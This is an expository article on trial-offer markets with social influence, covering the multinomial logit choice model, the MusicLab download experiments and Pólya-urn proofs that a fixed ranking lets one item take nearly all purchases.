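# How a fixed ranking can send nearly all demand to one item

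## Visibility, appeal, quality and past purchases in one model of choice

In a trial-offer market, a visitor tries an item from a list and then decides whether to buy or download it. Online music shops, bookshops and app stores work roughly this way. For example, people play a song before they download it, or read a sample chapter before they pay for the book. Many of these sites also show how often earlier visitors bought each item, which helps popular items sell more because people tend to try what others have bought. Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2018), in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, proved that when a site lists its items in a fixed order of quality, one item's share of all purchases tends to 1 as purchases accumulate. They call this outcome a monopoly, regardless of who owns the item or sets its price.

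Suppose a music site lists three songs by unknown bands in a single column, with 120 downloads shown for the top song, 45 for the middle one and 30 for the bottom one. A visitor who has never heard of the bands must choose what to play mostly from the titles, counts and order. If she plays the middle song, likes it and downloads it, its count rises to 46. The next visitor is then slightly more likely to play the song and therefore to download it. If he does, the visitor after him sees 47. If the first visitor had played the song and disliked it, the page would not have changed, because the site shows downloads and not plays.

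Past purchases can influence the next visitor through the displayed download count and through position, since many sites sort by sales and more people notice a song that is higher on the screen. *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets* (Zhu, Cheung and Xie, 2025) uses separate equations for how users' choices change the items' popularity and how the platform changes their visibility. Separating them is useful because the platform can remove the visibility effect by using a static ranking, an order of items that does not change with purchases. The middle song then stays in the middle whether it has 46 downloads or 46,000. But the feedback continues, because the displayed count still rises and visitors still respond to it.

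### What goes into the model

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues built the standard model of this loop in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012) to reproduce the results of MusicLab, a web experiment in which about 14,000 people sampled and downloaded unfamiliar songs. In the model, a visitor first picks an item to try, then decides whether to buy it.

Each position in the list has a visibility, v, which measures how much that position raises the chance that a visitor tries the item there. Only the ratios of visibilities matter, so 0.8 and 0.4 are equivalent to 2 and 1. Visibility mostly falls from top to bottom, though in MusicLab's single column the last song also drew extra plays.

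Appeal, a, is how attractive an item seems from its title or description, before anyone tries it. Quality, q, is the probability that someone who has tried the item buys it. A record that one listener in ten downloads has a quality of 0.1, regardless of what critics think of it. The popularity signal, d, is the number of purchases so far, which visitors see beside the title.

The model adds appeal and purchases together, as a + d, so both must be in the same unit. Krumme and colleagues measured a song's appeal by how often people played it when they saw no download counts, then multiplied it by a constant. They chose the constant that made their simulations best match the real markets, which was 200 for songs in a column and 900 for songs in a grid. If appeal is a song's share of all plays, then with 48 songs the average song's appeal was worth about 4 downloads in the column and about 19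 in the grid. From here on, a stands for appeal measured in purchases. *Transient dynamics in trial-offer markets with social influence* (Altszyler, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) showed with a change of variables that appeal then acts exactly like initial purchases. A song with an appeal of 4 and no downloads has the same prospects as an equally good, equally well-placed song with 3 downloads and an appeal of 1.

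In this model, the count influences which song a visitor plays but has no effect on whether she then downloads it. Krumme and colleagues support this restriction with the finding that appeal and quality were almost uncorrelated across songs (R² = 0.012). That finding gives only limited support, because it comes from participants who saw no counts and so cannot show how a large count would have swayed them once they had listened. Stronger support comes from simulations with a fixed q for each song, which came close to the inequality and unpredictability of the real markets.

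### The multinomial logit

The model uses a multinomial logit to turn these numbers into a choice. Every option has a positive weight, and a person picks each option with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Songs with weights 5, 3 and 2 get 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the trials.

There is a justification for this form in terms of utility, meaning how much a person wants an option. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the early models of Thurstone and Luce went with a psychological view of choice as intrinsically random, whereas the economist Daniel McFadden treated it as deterministic. On McFadden's account each person takes the option with the highest utility. Part of that utility is common to everyone with the same observed attributes, part of it is invisible to the analyst,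 and the probabilities describe what the analyst does not know. For the trial step, the utility of item i is

Uᵢ = ln vᵢ + ln(aᵢ + dᵢ) + εᵢ

where vᵢ is the visibility of the position that item i occupies and εᵢ is the invisible part, an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right). Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing Expected Profit in a Multinomial Logit Model with Position Bias*, handle position in this way. Moving an item to a slot of visibility v shifts its utility by ln v, and since exponentials turn sums into products, the shift multiplies the item's weight by v.

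The simple ratio follows from the Gumbel noise. If ε has a standard Gumbel distribution, then e^(−ε) has an exponential distribution, like the waiting time for a random event. So e^(−Uᵢ) is the waiting time for an event that occurs at the rate vᵢ(aᵢ + dᵢ), which is item i's weight. The item with the highest utility is the one whose event comes first. Since the events are independent, the probability that item i's event comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates.

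The logarithm also makes early sales matter far more than late ones. Raising an item's a + d from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 to its utility, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds only 0.01.

The logit makes the strong assumption that the odds between two items are the ratio of their weights, regardless of what other items are available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a ballad and a metal track have equal weights, so that each gets half the trials. If a second, nearly identical ballad with the same weight is added, the logit gives each song a third, and the metal track loses a sixth of all trials to a song its fans would never play. More plausibly, the two ballads would share the half that went to the original one. According to the documentation for the statistics package Stata, the plausibility of the property depends on whether the random parts of utility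 are independent across alternatives. Those parts are plainly not independent for two similar ballads.

The property also requires the items to keep their positions. Abeliuk and colleagues give an example in which a shop with one product adds a more profitable one, puts it on top and moves the old product down a slot. The chance that a customer buys nothing rises from 0.143 to 0.167, even though the shop now offers two products.

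E-commerce researchers have simpler models of lists. The most common one multiplies a position effect by a relevance effect to get each link's click rate, regardless of what else is on the page. In a cascade model, people read from the top and look at the next link only if they did not select the last one. A surge in one song's downloads would not hurt the other songs if click rates were independent, but in the logit it lowers every other song's chance, because all of them compete for the same visitor's trial.

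### From a trial to the next purchase

With the weights in place, the probability that the next visitor tries item i is

vᵢ(aᵢ + dᵢ) / Σⱼ vⱼ(aⱼ + dⱼ)

She then buys it with probability qᵢ, so the chance that this particular visitor buys item i is the expression above times qᵢ. Adding these chances over all items gives the efficiency of the market, the expected number of purchases per visitor:

λ = Σⱼ vⱼqⱼ(aⱼ + dⱼ) / Σⱼ vⱼ(aⱼ + dⱼ)

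This is a weighted average of the qualities, in which the weight of each item is its chance of a trial.

Most of the theory concerns a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next purchase, whenever it comes, is of item i. Visitors who buy nothing change no counts, so whoever arrives after them faces exactly the same odds. The next purchase is therefore of item i if the present visitor buys i, or if she buys nothing and the following visitor buys i, or if both of them buy nothing and the one after that buys i, and so on. Write Pᵢ for the chance that a given visitor buys i. The total is

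Pᵢ × [1 + (1 − λ) + (1 − λ)² + …] = Pᵢ / λ

The denominators of Pᵢ and λ are the same sum, so they cancel, and what remains is

P(next purchase is i) = wᵢ(aᵢ + dᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(aⱼ + dⱼ), with wᵢ = vᵢqᵢ

Van Hentenryck and colleagues prove the formula with the same geometric series. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues, 2015) extends the formula to signals other than the plain count by replacing a + d with any positive function of an item's market share (its purchases divided by all purchases so far).

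The number w is the visibility-weighted quality of an item in its assigned position. Since visibility and quality appear only as a product, doubling an item's visibility and halving its quality leaves its chance of getting the next purchase unchanged. The two affect the shop differently, however, because higher quality always raises λ, while extra visibility for an item of below-average quality lowers it. Multiplying every quality by the same factor changes only the pace. Altszyler and colleagues make this point for two items without positions, where the ratio of the qualities determines how the market develops and their absolute size determines only how fast.

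Some of the model's simplifications are harmless for the same reason. Real visitors may leave without trying anything, and Abeliuk and colleagues allow for this by adding 1 to the denominator as the weight of leaving. This makes purchases rarer, but the added weight cancels out of the next-purchase formula, just as failed trials do. Real visitors may also try several items in a row. *Trial-Offer Markets with Continuation* (2016) proves that a market that allows this reduces to the original one.

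The assumption that a position has the same visibility for every item is more doubtful. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits*, describe the product of a position effect and an item's attraction as a classic and widely used specification, but show a case where it fits badly. They plotted click rates by position in about 400,000 Expedia hotel searches, separately for hotels with four or five stars and hotels with one or two, each relative to the group's own click rate in the top slot. The two curves should roughly coincide under the standard assumption, but they clearly differ. The paper's alternative gives every pair of item and position a separate attraction, which for 50 songs in 50 slots means 2,500 parameters instead of 100. The misfit matters less for a static ranking, because each item stays in one slot and so has a single w. It becomes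 a problem when predicting what a different order would do.

### Ranking policies

A static ranking can use any fixed order. The quality ranking puts the highest-quality item in the most visible position, the second-best in the second most visible, and so on. It is static if the platform knows the qualities and they don't change. In practice, the platform has to estimate q from purchases per trial, and the order can shift while the estimates settle. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015), in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, simulated this estimation by starting with ten test trials of each song and then counting every later trial and download. The estimates quickly approached the true values.

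Under the popularity ranking, the platform re-sorts the list by the number of purchases so far. This opens the position channel again.

The performance ranking, which comes from the same 2015 paper, is an order that the platform recomputes at each step to maximise λ, the chance that the next visitor buys something. That may sound like the quality ranking under another name, but the two can differ. To see why, note that an order achieves an efficiency of at least λ exactly when

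Σᵢ vᵢ(aᵢ + dᵢ)(qᵢ − λ) ≥ 0

This sum is largest when the most visible slot goes to the item with the largest value of (a + d)(q − λ), the next most visible slot goes to the item with the second-largest value, and so on. The order therefore depends on each item's appeal and past purchases as well as its quality.

Van Hentenryck and colleagues give an example with three products, of quality 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 and appeal 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9, so the worst product is by far the most attractive at first sight. The three positions have visibilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.01. For the first visitor, the quality ranking has an efficiency of 0.458. Swapping the top two products gives the performance ranking, with an efficiency of 0.463. At λ = 0.463, the best product scores 0.01 × (0.8 − 0.463), or 0.0034, and the middling one scores 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.463), or 0.0037. The best product has so little appeal that few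 people would try it even in the top position, whereas the middling product in that position takes many trials away from the worst one.

### A market with two items

A smaller market with two positions, whose visibilities are 0.8 and 0.4, shows most of the mechanics. (In Van Hentenryck and colleagues' simulations of a 50-song list, visibility ranged from 0.8 down to 0.2.) Item A has quality 0.3 and item B has quality 0.5. Both start with the same appeal and no purchases, so the appeals cancel and the first visitor's probabilities depend only on visibility and quality.

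| Order | Item | Visibility v | First visitor tries it | First visitor buys it | w = v × q | First purchase is this item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on top | A | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.24 | 0.545 |
| A on top | B | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.20 | 0.455 |
| B on top | A | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.100 | 0.12 | 0.231 |
| B on top | B | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.40 | 0.769 |

With A on top, the first purchase is more likely to go to A than to B, even though A is the worse item, because the top slot doubles A's visibility relative to B and B's advantage in quality is only 5 to 3. The efficiency is 0.367, or one purchase for every 2.7 visitors. With B on top, it is 0.433, or one purchase for every 2.3 visitors.

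The order with B on top is both the quality ranking and the performance ranking, and it remains so after any number of purchases. With only two items, λ is an average of their qualities, so reordering can raise it only by steering more visitors towards the better item. The two policies can differ only when there are at least three items.

The same market shows the size of the two popularity channels, purchase count and position. Suppose each item's appeal is worth one purchase, A is on top, and the first purchase happens to be of B. If the order stays fixed, B's weight is now 0.4 × 2 and A's is 0.8 × 1, so the count alone raises the chance that the next visitor tries B from 0.33 to 0.50. Under the popularity ranking, B also moves to the top. B's weight is then 0.8 × 2 and A's is 0.4 × 1, so B's chance rises to 0.80.

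If each item's appeal is instead worth ten purchases, one purchase of B raises its chance of being chosen only from 0.33 to 0.35 when the ranking stays fixed, because one is a small addition to ten. Re-sorting by sales still raises it to 0.69, because B moves to the top whether it leads by one purchase or a thousand.

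## Inequality and unpredictability in the MusicLab experiments

In the two-item market, one early purchase could change what later visitors tried. Sales records cannot show how much such chance events matter in a real market, because each market has only one history. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that avoided this problem by running the same market several times at once. The experiment's website, MusicLab, offered the same 48 songs to 14,341 people, most of them from an American website for teenagers. It randomly divided them into groups that could not see other groups' downloads.

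### The same songs in parallel worlds

The songs had to be unknown so that outside fame would not affect participants' choices. The researchers drew a random sample of bands from a music-hosting site, dropped those that toured widely or already had many visitors, and kept 48 that agreed to take part. They also asked participants about three similar bands left out of the experiment. Between 10 and 20 per cent said they had heard of each one, but 14 per cent said they had heard of Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had invented.

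A fifth of the participants went into an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into eight social-influence worlds of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. Participants could play as many songs as they liked, and after each one they rated it and decided whether to download it. Each participant could add only one download to a song's count.

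The 2006 paper covers two experiments. In experiment 1, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a three-column grid, in a new random order for each participant. No song had a lasting advantage of position, and downloads did not affect position, as in a static ranking. Feedback therefore ran only through the displayed download count. In experiment 2, with 7,192 people, the influence worlds showed the songs in a single column sorted by downloads, which added feedback through position.

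Participants favoured popular songs in both arrangements, but much more so when the songs were sorted in a column. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that a participant in experiment 1 had about a 20 per cent chance of playing the song that was then most popular, against 7 per cent for a song of average popularity. In experiment 2, which used the sorted column, the chance was almost 50 per cent for the top song and about 5 per cent for one in the middle. Experiment 2 strengthened the influence of both download counts and position, so this comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

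### How unequal the markets became

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists usually apply to incomes. Write mᵢ for the market share of song i and S for the number of songs. The coefficient adds up the differences in share over all ordered pairs of songs and divides by 2S:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S

The Gini coefficient G is 0 if all songs have the same share. If one song has every download, G is (S − 1)/S, which is 0.98 for 48 songs. For three songs with 120, 45 and 30 downloads, G is 0.31.

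In experiment 1, the Gini coefficients of the eight influence worlds ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, compared with 0.24 in the independent condition. In experiment 2, they ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, compared with 0.19. Every world with the sorted column (experiment 2) was therefore more unequal than any world with the grid (experiment 1). The median for the influence worlds rose from 0.34 to 0.50. *The puzzling nature of success in cultural markets* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2008) compares this increase to the difference in income inequality between France and Nigeria.

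Still, no song came close to taking the whole market. The same slides plot every song's share in every world on a scale that ends at 20 per cent. The leading songs had several times the average share, which was about 2 per cent.

### How much the worlds differed

For unpredictability, the researchers compared the same song across worlds. They took the difference in its market share between two worlds and averaged this over all 28 pairs of worlds:

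uᵢ = average over pairs of worlds j, k of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ|

The unpredictability of the market, U, is the average of uᵢ over all songs. It is 0 if each song's share is the same in every world.

*Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008) lists the downloads of "This Upcoming Winter" by Ember Sky in the eight worlds of experiment 1: 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28. The worlds averaged about 830 downloads across all songs, so this song's share ranged from roughly 1 to 5 per cent, although every world had the same songs and participants were assigned to worlds at random.

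Some of that spread would occur even if nobody saw any counts. To find out how much, the researchers made the independent condition twice as large as an influence world, split it at random into halves, compared the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times. Krumme and colleagues tabulate U as 0.008 with influence and 0.005 without it in experiment 1, and as 0.0127 with influence and 0.004 without it in experiment 2. An average song's share is 0.021, so in experiment 2 a song's share typically differed between two influence worlds by about 60 per cent of an average share. The independent figures are close to sampling noise, since U would be about 0.005 if two groups each made 1,100 random downloads from 48 equally popular songs.

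The increase in unpredictability from the independent condition to the influence worlds is statistically significant in both experiments (p < 0.01). The evidence for an increase from experiment 1 to experiment 2 is weaker. The 2006 abstract reports this increase on equal terms with the increase in inequality, but Salganik and Watts later estimated it at about 50 per cent with p ≈ 0.06, which falls short of the usual standard for significance. The share of female recruits also rose from 36 to 74 per cent between the experiments, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

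Outcomes were partly predictable. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its market share in the independent condition. In the trial-offer model, that share reflects the product of appeal and quality, since a song needs both plays and listeners who like it. Songs with a high independent share never did very badly in the influence worlds, and songs with a low one never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Averaged over the eight worlds, the songs' ranks in experiment 1 correlated at 0.93 with their ranks in experiment 2. Luck affected individual worlds more than the average, and it mattered most for the best songs, whose shares varied most from world to world.

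### Other listeners

Salganik and Watts then repeated experiment 2 with 2,930 people recruited from an unrelated web study, who joined two influence worlds and one independent condition. These participants were older, more often male and more international than those in experiment 2. They each played twice as many songs (7.2 against 3.5 in the influence worlds) and were half as likely to download what they heard.

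Inequality in the two influence worlds was similar to that in experiment 2. Unpredictability was again higher with influence than without it, but seemed lower than in experiment 2, although two worlds give only one pair to compare. The researchers suspect that people who play more songs are less likely to miss a good one. That fits a model in which download counts influence which songs people try.

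Different songs did well with this audience. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by the singer Dante, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of experiment 2, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Salganik and Watts measured how well one market could predict another by adding up the errors in the predicted market shares of all songs. Guessing an equal share for every song in an influence world of experiment 2 gave a total error of 0.77. Using the shares from the independent condition of the same experiment reduced it to 0.65 (16 per cent). Sampling noise explains only part of the remaining error, since two random halves of the independent condition differed by about 0.19 on the same scale.

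In the new experiment, independent shares cut the error by 38 per cent. But the outcome of an influence world in one experiment was almost useless for predicting an influence world in the other. It reduced the error by 2 per cent in one direction and increased it by 3 per cent in the other. On this evidence, which the researchers call suggestive, a record company would have done about as well by guessing as by relying on a song's success in a foreign market.

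### Turning the chart upside down

The parallel worlds differ by chance. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) deliberately put a large error into the counts to see whether false popularity would become real. Of the 12,207 participants, 9,996 were new and 2,211 came from the experiment just described. The researchers started three new worlds with the counts that 752 of those earlier participants had built up in one influence world.

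One world kept the true download counts. In the other two, the researchers inverted the counts, so that the most downloaded song received the count of the least downloaded, the second most downloaded received the count of the second least, and so on. For instance, "It Does What Its Told" by Go Mordecai started with 31 downloads instead of its true 10. After that, the counts rose only with real downloads, and the site sorted the songs by the displayed counts.

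For most songs, the false popularity became real. Songs that the inversion had pushed down tended to stay down, and those it had raised kept much of their advantage. The very best songs were the exceptions and recovered in the long run.

Their recovery suggests that a large enough difference in quality can overcome a bad start even when the site sorts by popularity. The layout may have helped, however, because the last position in the column drew extra plays even when the order was random, and the inversion put the best song there. Other good songs in the lower half did not have this advantage. Each world had about 2,000 participants, so the experiment does not show whether those songs would have recovered later.

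The inverted worlds had 2,197 and 2,160 downloads, each about a quarter fewer than the 2,898 in the unchanged world. Readers can use Salganik's figures to separate how much people played from how often they downloaded what they played.

| World | Participants | Songs played per person | Downloads per play | Downloads per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True counts | 2,015 | 7.2 | 20.1% | 1.44 |
| Inverted, first | 2,014 | 6.2 | 17.6% | 1.09 |
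| Inverted, second | 1,970 | 6.4 | 17.1% | 1.10 |
| No counts | 3,997 | 7.5 | 16.9% | 1.27 |

The trial-offer model explains the drop in downloads per play, because false counts send people to songs they are less likely to want. It doesn't explain the drop in plays, since it gives each visitor a single trial. People who met weak songs at the top of the list may have given up sooner. Together, the two drops left participants in the inverted worlds with fewer downloads than people who saw no counts, who in turn had fewer than people who saw true counts.

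### Pictures instead of songs

*Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) applied the design to pictures. Visitors to a website voted for the hybrid animals they liked, which an image generator had made by blending existing species, such as a hammerhead shark and a macaw. Sixteen worlds started with the same 47 animals, and users could add new ones. In half of the worlds, each picture showed its vote count and was larger the more votes it had. In the other half, the pictures showed no counts and were all the same size. Within each half, some worlds arranged the pictures in a list and others in a cloud that visitors could see at a glance.

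Showing vote counts raised the Gini coefficient by 0.077, from a baseline of 0.623 for lists without counts (p = 0.002). It also raised unpredictability by 0.010, from 0.016 (p = 0.005). Most worlds came to favour animals with a head, eyes and a nose, but several, all with visible votes, came to favour underwater creatures with none of these features.

The baseline Gini is not comparable with MusicLab's because only 549 people voted, casting 2,370 votes, or about 150 per world. So few votes spread over many pictures look unequal whatever people's tastes are. Choices in the worlds without vote counts were also not wholly independent of earlier votes. According to the paper, the lists were in order of votes in both conditions, and past votes helped determine which pictures the site showed. The effect of 0.077 is therefore closer to the effect of adding visible counts to a popularity ranking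 than to the whole effect of social influence.

The inequality analysis followed a preregistered plan, but the team stopped before reaching its target of 1,000 people. It also changed the unpredictability measure after preregistration, and treated 24 pairs of worlds as separate observations although each world belongs to three pairs. The increase in unpredictability is therefore less certain than the p-value indicates. Epstein and colleagues describe the outcome as a winner-take-all market, but a higher Gini coefficient is not enough to support that claim.

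Trying an item and choosing it are also harder to separate with pictures. Epstein and colleagues treat a vote as equivalent to the first step in MusicLab, choosing a song to play. But a person who votes for a picture has already seen it, much as a person who downloads a song has already heard it. If a vote is more like a download, other people's votes may also have influenced which pictures visitors chose after seeing them. Alternatively, large pictures near the top may have received more votes because visitors never reached the rest.

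Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli attempted a replication in 2018, in a supervised computer room with only 10 songs, and found no effect of social influence. Epstein and colleagues point out that everyone there had time to play every song, so nobody needed the counts to decide what to try. The trial-offer model also implies that the counts can't change which songs people try if every visitor tries them all.

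### Fitting the trial-offer model

Krumme and colleagues tested whether the two-step model could reproduce MusicLab's numbers. They took each song's appeal and quality, and the visibility of each position, from the independent condition. They simulated eight worlds of 2,700 plays for the grid and eight of 2,500 plays for the column. They adjusted only the constant that converts appeal into downloads (900 for the grid, 200 for the column).

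| Experiment | Condition | Gini, observed | Gini, simulated | U, observed | U, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (grid) | Influence | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.0080 | 0.0072 |
| 1 (grid) | Independent | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.0050 | 0.0053 |
| 2 (sorted column) | Influence | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.0127 | 0.0120 |
| 2 (sorted column) | Independent | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.0040 | 0.0050 |

The final values are close for experiment 2, but the fit is looser for experiment 1. In experiment 1, the simulated Gini had a root-mean-square error of 0.093 over the course of the market, nearly as large as the whole effect of influence on the Gini in that experiment. Part of the excess may come from the simulated runs being longer, since they reached 900 to 1,100 downloads while the real grid worlds averaged about 830.

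The two constants imply very different speeds of feedback. If appeal is a song's share of all plays, the appeals of the 48 songs add up to the constant. In the column, accumulated downloads outweighed the songs' combined appeal after the first 200 downloads, and by the end they made up about five-sixths of the sum of the two. In the grid, appeal still made up slightly more than half when the experiment stopped. Krumme and colleagues suggest that people use the counts differently when all the songs fit on one screen. Neither value makes it possible to predict the constant for another site.

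Because the constant is adjustable, the simulations also give weaker support to the claim that counts affect only which songs listeners try. If a high count also made listeners a little more willing to download, popular songs would pull further ahead. A model without that effect could produce much the same inequality with a smaller constant, which gives the counts more weight in the choice of what to play.

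In the 2009 study, people downloaded 19.3 per cent of the songs they played in the influence worlds and 14.3 per cent in the independent condition. The download counts may have made them more willing to download, or merely led them to better songs. Comparing the same song across worlds rules out the second explanation. "This Upcoming Winter" had a download rate of 35 per cent in the four worlds where people played it most and 24 per cent in the other four. This difference is consistent with influence on downloading, but one song isn't enough to establish it, because a lucky run of early downloads would raise both the rate and the number of later plays, even if the song's quality were fixed.

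### What 1,000 downloads can show about the long run

The fit shows that inequality and unpredictability of about the observed size arise within 1,000 downloads if people choose what to play partly by past downloads and then download at a fixed rate. No more complicated form of copying is needed. It is much harder to infer whether one song would eventually take the whole market.

Salganik and colleagues note that both measures had levelled off by the end, and conclude that more participants would probably not have changed the results much. That is reasonable for a few hundred more people. Over longer periods, a flat curve is weak evidence, because market shares move more slowly as downloads accumulate. One more download can change a song's share by up to a percentage point after 100 downloads, but by no more than a tenth of a point after 1,000. In the model, any drift between 500 and 1,000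 downloads would take roughly another 1,000 to repeat. When Krumme and colleagues ran their simulation far beyond the length of the experiment, the simulated market became steadily more unequal.

Longer experiments with people suggest that quality affects which item becomes popular. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes*, ran each trial until it converged, and the better alternative eventually became the more popular one every time. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) finds that choices between two items correct themselves in this way when the pull of a slight majority is weaker than the difference in quality. When the pull is stronger, an early lead can become permanent. MusicLab's unequal worlds could therefore be early stages of a market in which the best song eventually leads, or of one in which an early leader stays ahead.

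Short runs also make it hard to determine exactly how people respond to the counts. Suppose two songs differ only in their downloads, with 60 for the first and 20 for the second. If influence is proportional to downloads, which is a signal exponent of 1, the first song attracts 3 times as many plays as the second. With an exponent of 0.9, it attracts 2.7 times as many. This difference is hard to detect in a few thousand plays spread over 48 songs, especially when the weight of appeal is also adjustable. Yet under a fixed ranking, the model predicts that the songs will share the market indefinitely if the exponent is 0.9, but that a single song will eventually take it over if the exponent is 1.

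## When a fixed ranking produces a single winner, and which one

If influence is exactly proportional to purchases and the platform never reorders its list, the market share of the item with the highest visibility-weighted quality, w, tends to 1 with probability 1 as purchases accumulate, provided no other item ties with it. Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2016) proved this for the quality ranking in *Aligning Popularity and Quality in Online Cultural Markets*. Berbeglia, Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck (2015) proved it for any static ranking in *The Benefits of Segmentation in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence*.

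The words "with probability 1" are needed because every buyer could pick a losing item forever, although the probability of this is zero. Under the quality ranking, the best item wins because it has both the highest quality and the most visible slot. The condition doesn't depend on appeal or early purchases, which can delay the win for a long time but can't change which item wins.

The two-item market with A on top, where w is 0.24 for A and 0.20 for B, shows why. Suppose B leads by 60 to 20, counting appeal as purchases. A has 25 per cent of the total, but its chance of getting the next purchase is 0.24 × 20 / (0.24 × 20 + 0.20 × 60), or 28.6 per cent, so on average the next purchase raises A's share. The same is true if B leads by 99 to 1, when A's share is 1 per cent and its chance is 1.2 per cent. But a lucky run could keep B ahead, and each purchase moves the shares less than the one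 before, so a proof has to rule out B staying ahead permanently by luck.

### The Pólya urn

An urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The first draw is white with probability 1/2. If it is white, the urn has two white balls and one black one, so the next draw is white with probability 2/3.

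Eggenberger and Pólya introduced this urn in 1923. *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010) describes it as a simple model of a contagious disease, in which a white ball stands for an infected patient and each infection makes the next one more likely. The fraction of white balls settles towards a limit determined by chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the limit is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1.

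The market becomes an urn if each item has its own colour and the amount of item i's colour is

Xᵢ = wᵢ(aᵢ + dᵢ)

The chance of drawing colour i is Xᵢ divided by the total, which is also the chance that the next purchase is of item i. A purchase of item i raises dᵢ by one and so adds wᵢ of colour i to the urn. Visitors who buy nothing don't change the urn. These amounts are rarely whole numbers, but *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (Janson, 2024) allows any non-negative amount of each colour.

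If each item's appeal counts as much as one purchase and A is on top, the urn starts with 0.24 units of A's colour and 0.20 of B's. One purchase of A raises the amount of its colour to 0.48 and the chance that the next purchase is also of A from 0.55 to 0.71. Every draw in the 1923 urn adds the same amount whatever the colour, but here a purchase of A adds a fifth more than a purchase of B, and this advantage compounds.

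### The published proof

Van Hentenryck and colleagues follow each colour's fraction of the urn. Write Zᵢ for item i's fraction and T for the total amount. A purchase of item i adds wᵢ both to its own colour and to the total, while a purchase of another item j adds wⱼ to the total only. Averaging over all the possible purchases gives

average change in Zᵢ ≈ Zᵢ(wᵢ − w̄) / T, where w̄ = Σⱼ wⱼZⱼ

The number w̄ is the average w, weighted by the current fractions. An item's fraction therefore tends to grow when its w is above this average and shrink when it is below.

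Since T grows roughly in proportion to the number of purchases, the thousandth purchase moves the fractions about a tenth as much as the hundredth did. Robbins and Monro first studied processes with steps that shrink in this way in 1951. The steps are of order 1/n, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a steady tendency can carry the fractions any distance. The sum of the squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, is finite, which keeps the accumulated effect of luck finite as well. In the long run the fractions therefore behave like solutions of a differential equation without any randomness:

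dzᵢ/dt = zᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)

Dividing by zᵢ and subtracting the same equation for another item k removes w̄, and the rest is easy to solve:

ln(zᵢ/zₖ) at time t = (wᵢ − wₖ)t + ln(zᵢ/zₖ) at time 0

If item i has the highest w, the right-hand side grows without limit for every rival k, so every rival's fraction tends to 0 and item i's fraction tends to 1. Item i's market share also tends to 1, because Xᵢ is a constant multiple of aᵢ + dᵢ.

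The published proof has a gap at this last step. It relies on a result that requires a single resting point that attracts the solution from every start. But the state in which B has the whole market is also a resting point, because the differential equation would keep the market there. A real market in which both items have some appeal never reaches that state exactly, but it might approach it, and luck becomes too weak there to push the market away because almost every purchase is of B. Maldonado's *Modelling consumer behaviour in the presence of network effects* (2020) gives a longer version of the proof that works directly with market shares, but the theorem it cites requires every resting point to be stable, and the state in which B has the whole market is unstable.

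In their preprint, Van Hentenryck and colleagues avoided the problem by using a theorem of Renlund's for an urn with two colours and extending it to longer lists by eliminating items one at a time. They first lowered the w of every item except the worst to that of the second-worst. The other items then act as a single rival with a higher w than the worst item's, so the worst item's share tends to 0 even though the change improved its odds. Its share must also tend to 0 in the original market, where its rivals are stronger. The same step then eliminates the second-worst item, and so on until only the winner remains.

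### Each item as its own growth process

A shorter argument removes the competition between items. It uses a technique that Athreya and Karlin introduced for urns, following a more general suggestion by Kac, according to *The continuum Pólya-like random walk* (2016).

We can model purchases by giving each item an alarm that rings at random moments, at the rate wᵢ(aᵢ + dᵢ), and counting each ring as a purchase. The next alarm to ring belongs to item i with probability equal to its rate divided by the sum of the rates, as in the race between waiting times that produced the multinomial logit. The order of purchases therefore has exactly the same probabilities as in the market. We use only the order of the rings, and the time between them doesn't represent days or visitors.

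The rate at which A's alarm rings depends on A's count and on nothing else, so A and B grow independently. This works because in a logit the odds between two items are the same whatever else is on the list. Over a short time, item i gains on average wᵢ times its present total, so its expected total grows exponentially:

average of (aᵢ + dᵢ) at time t = aᵢ × e^(wᵢt)

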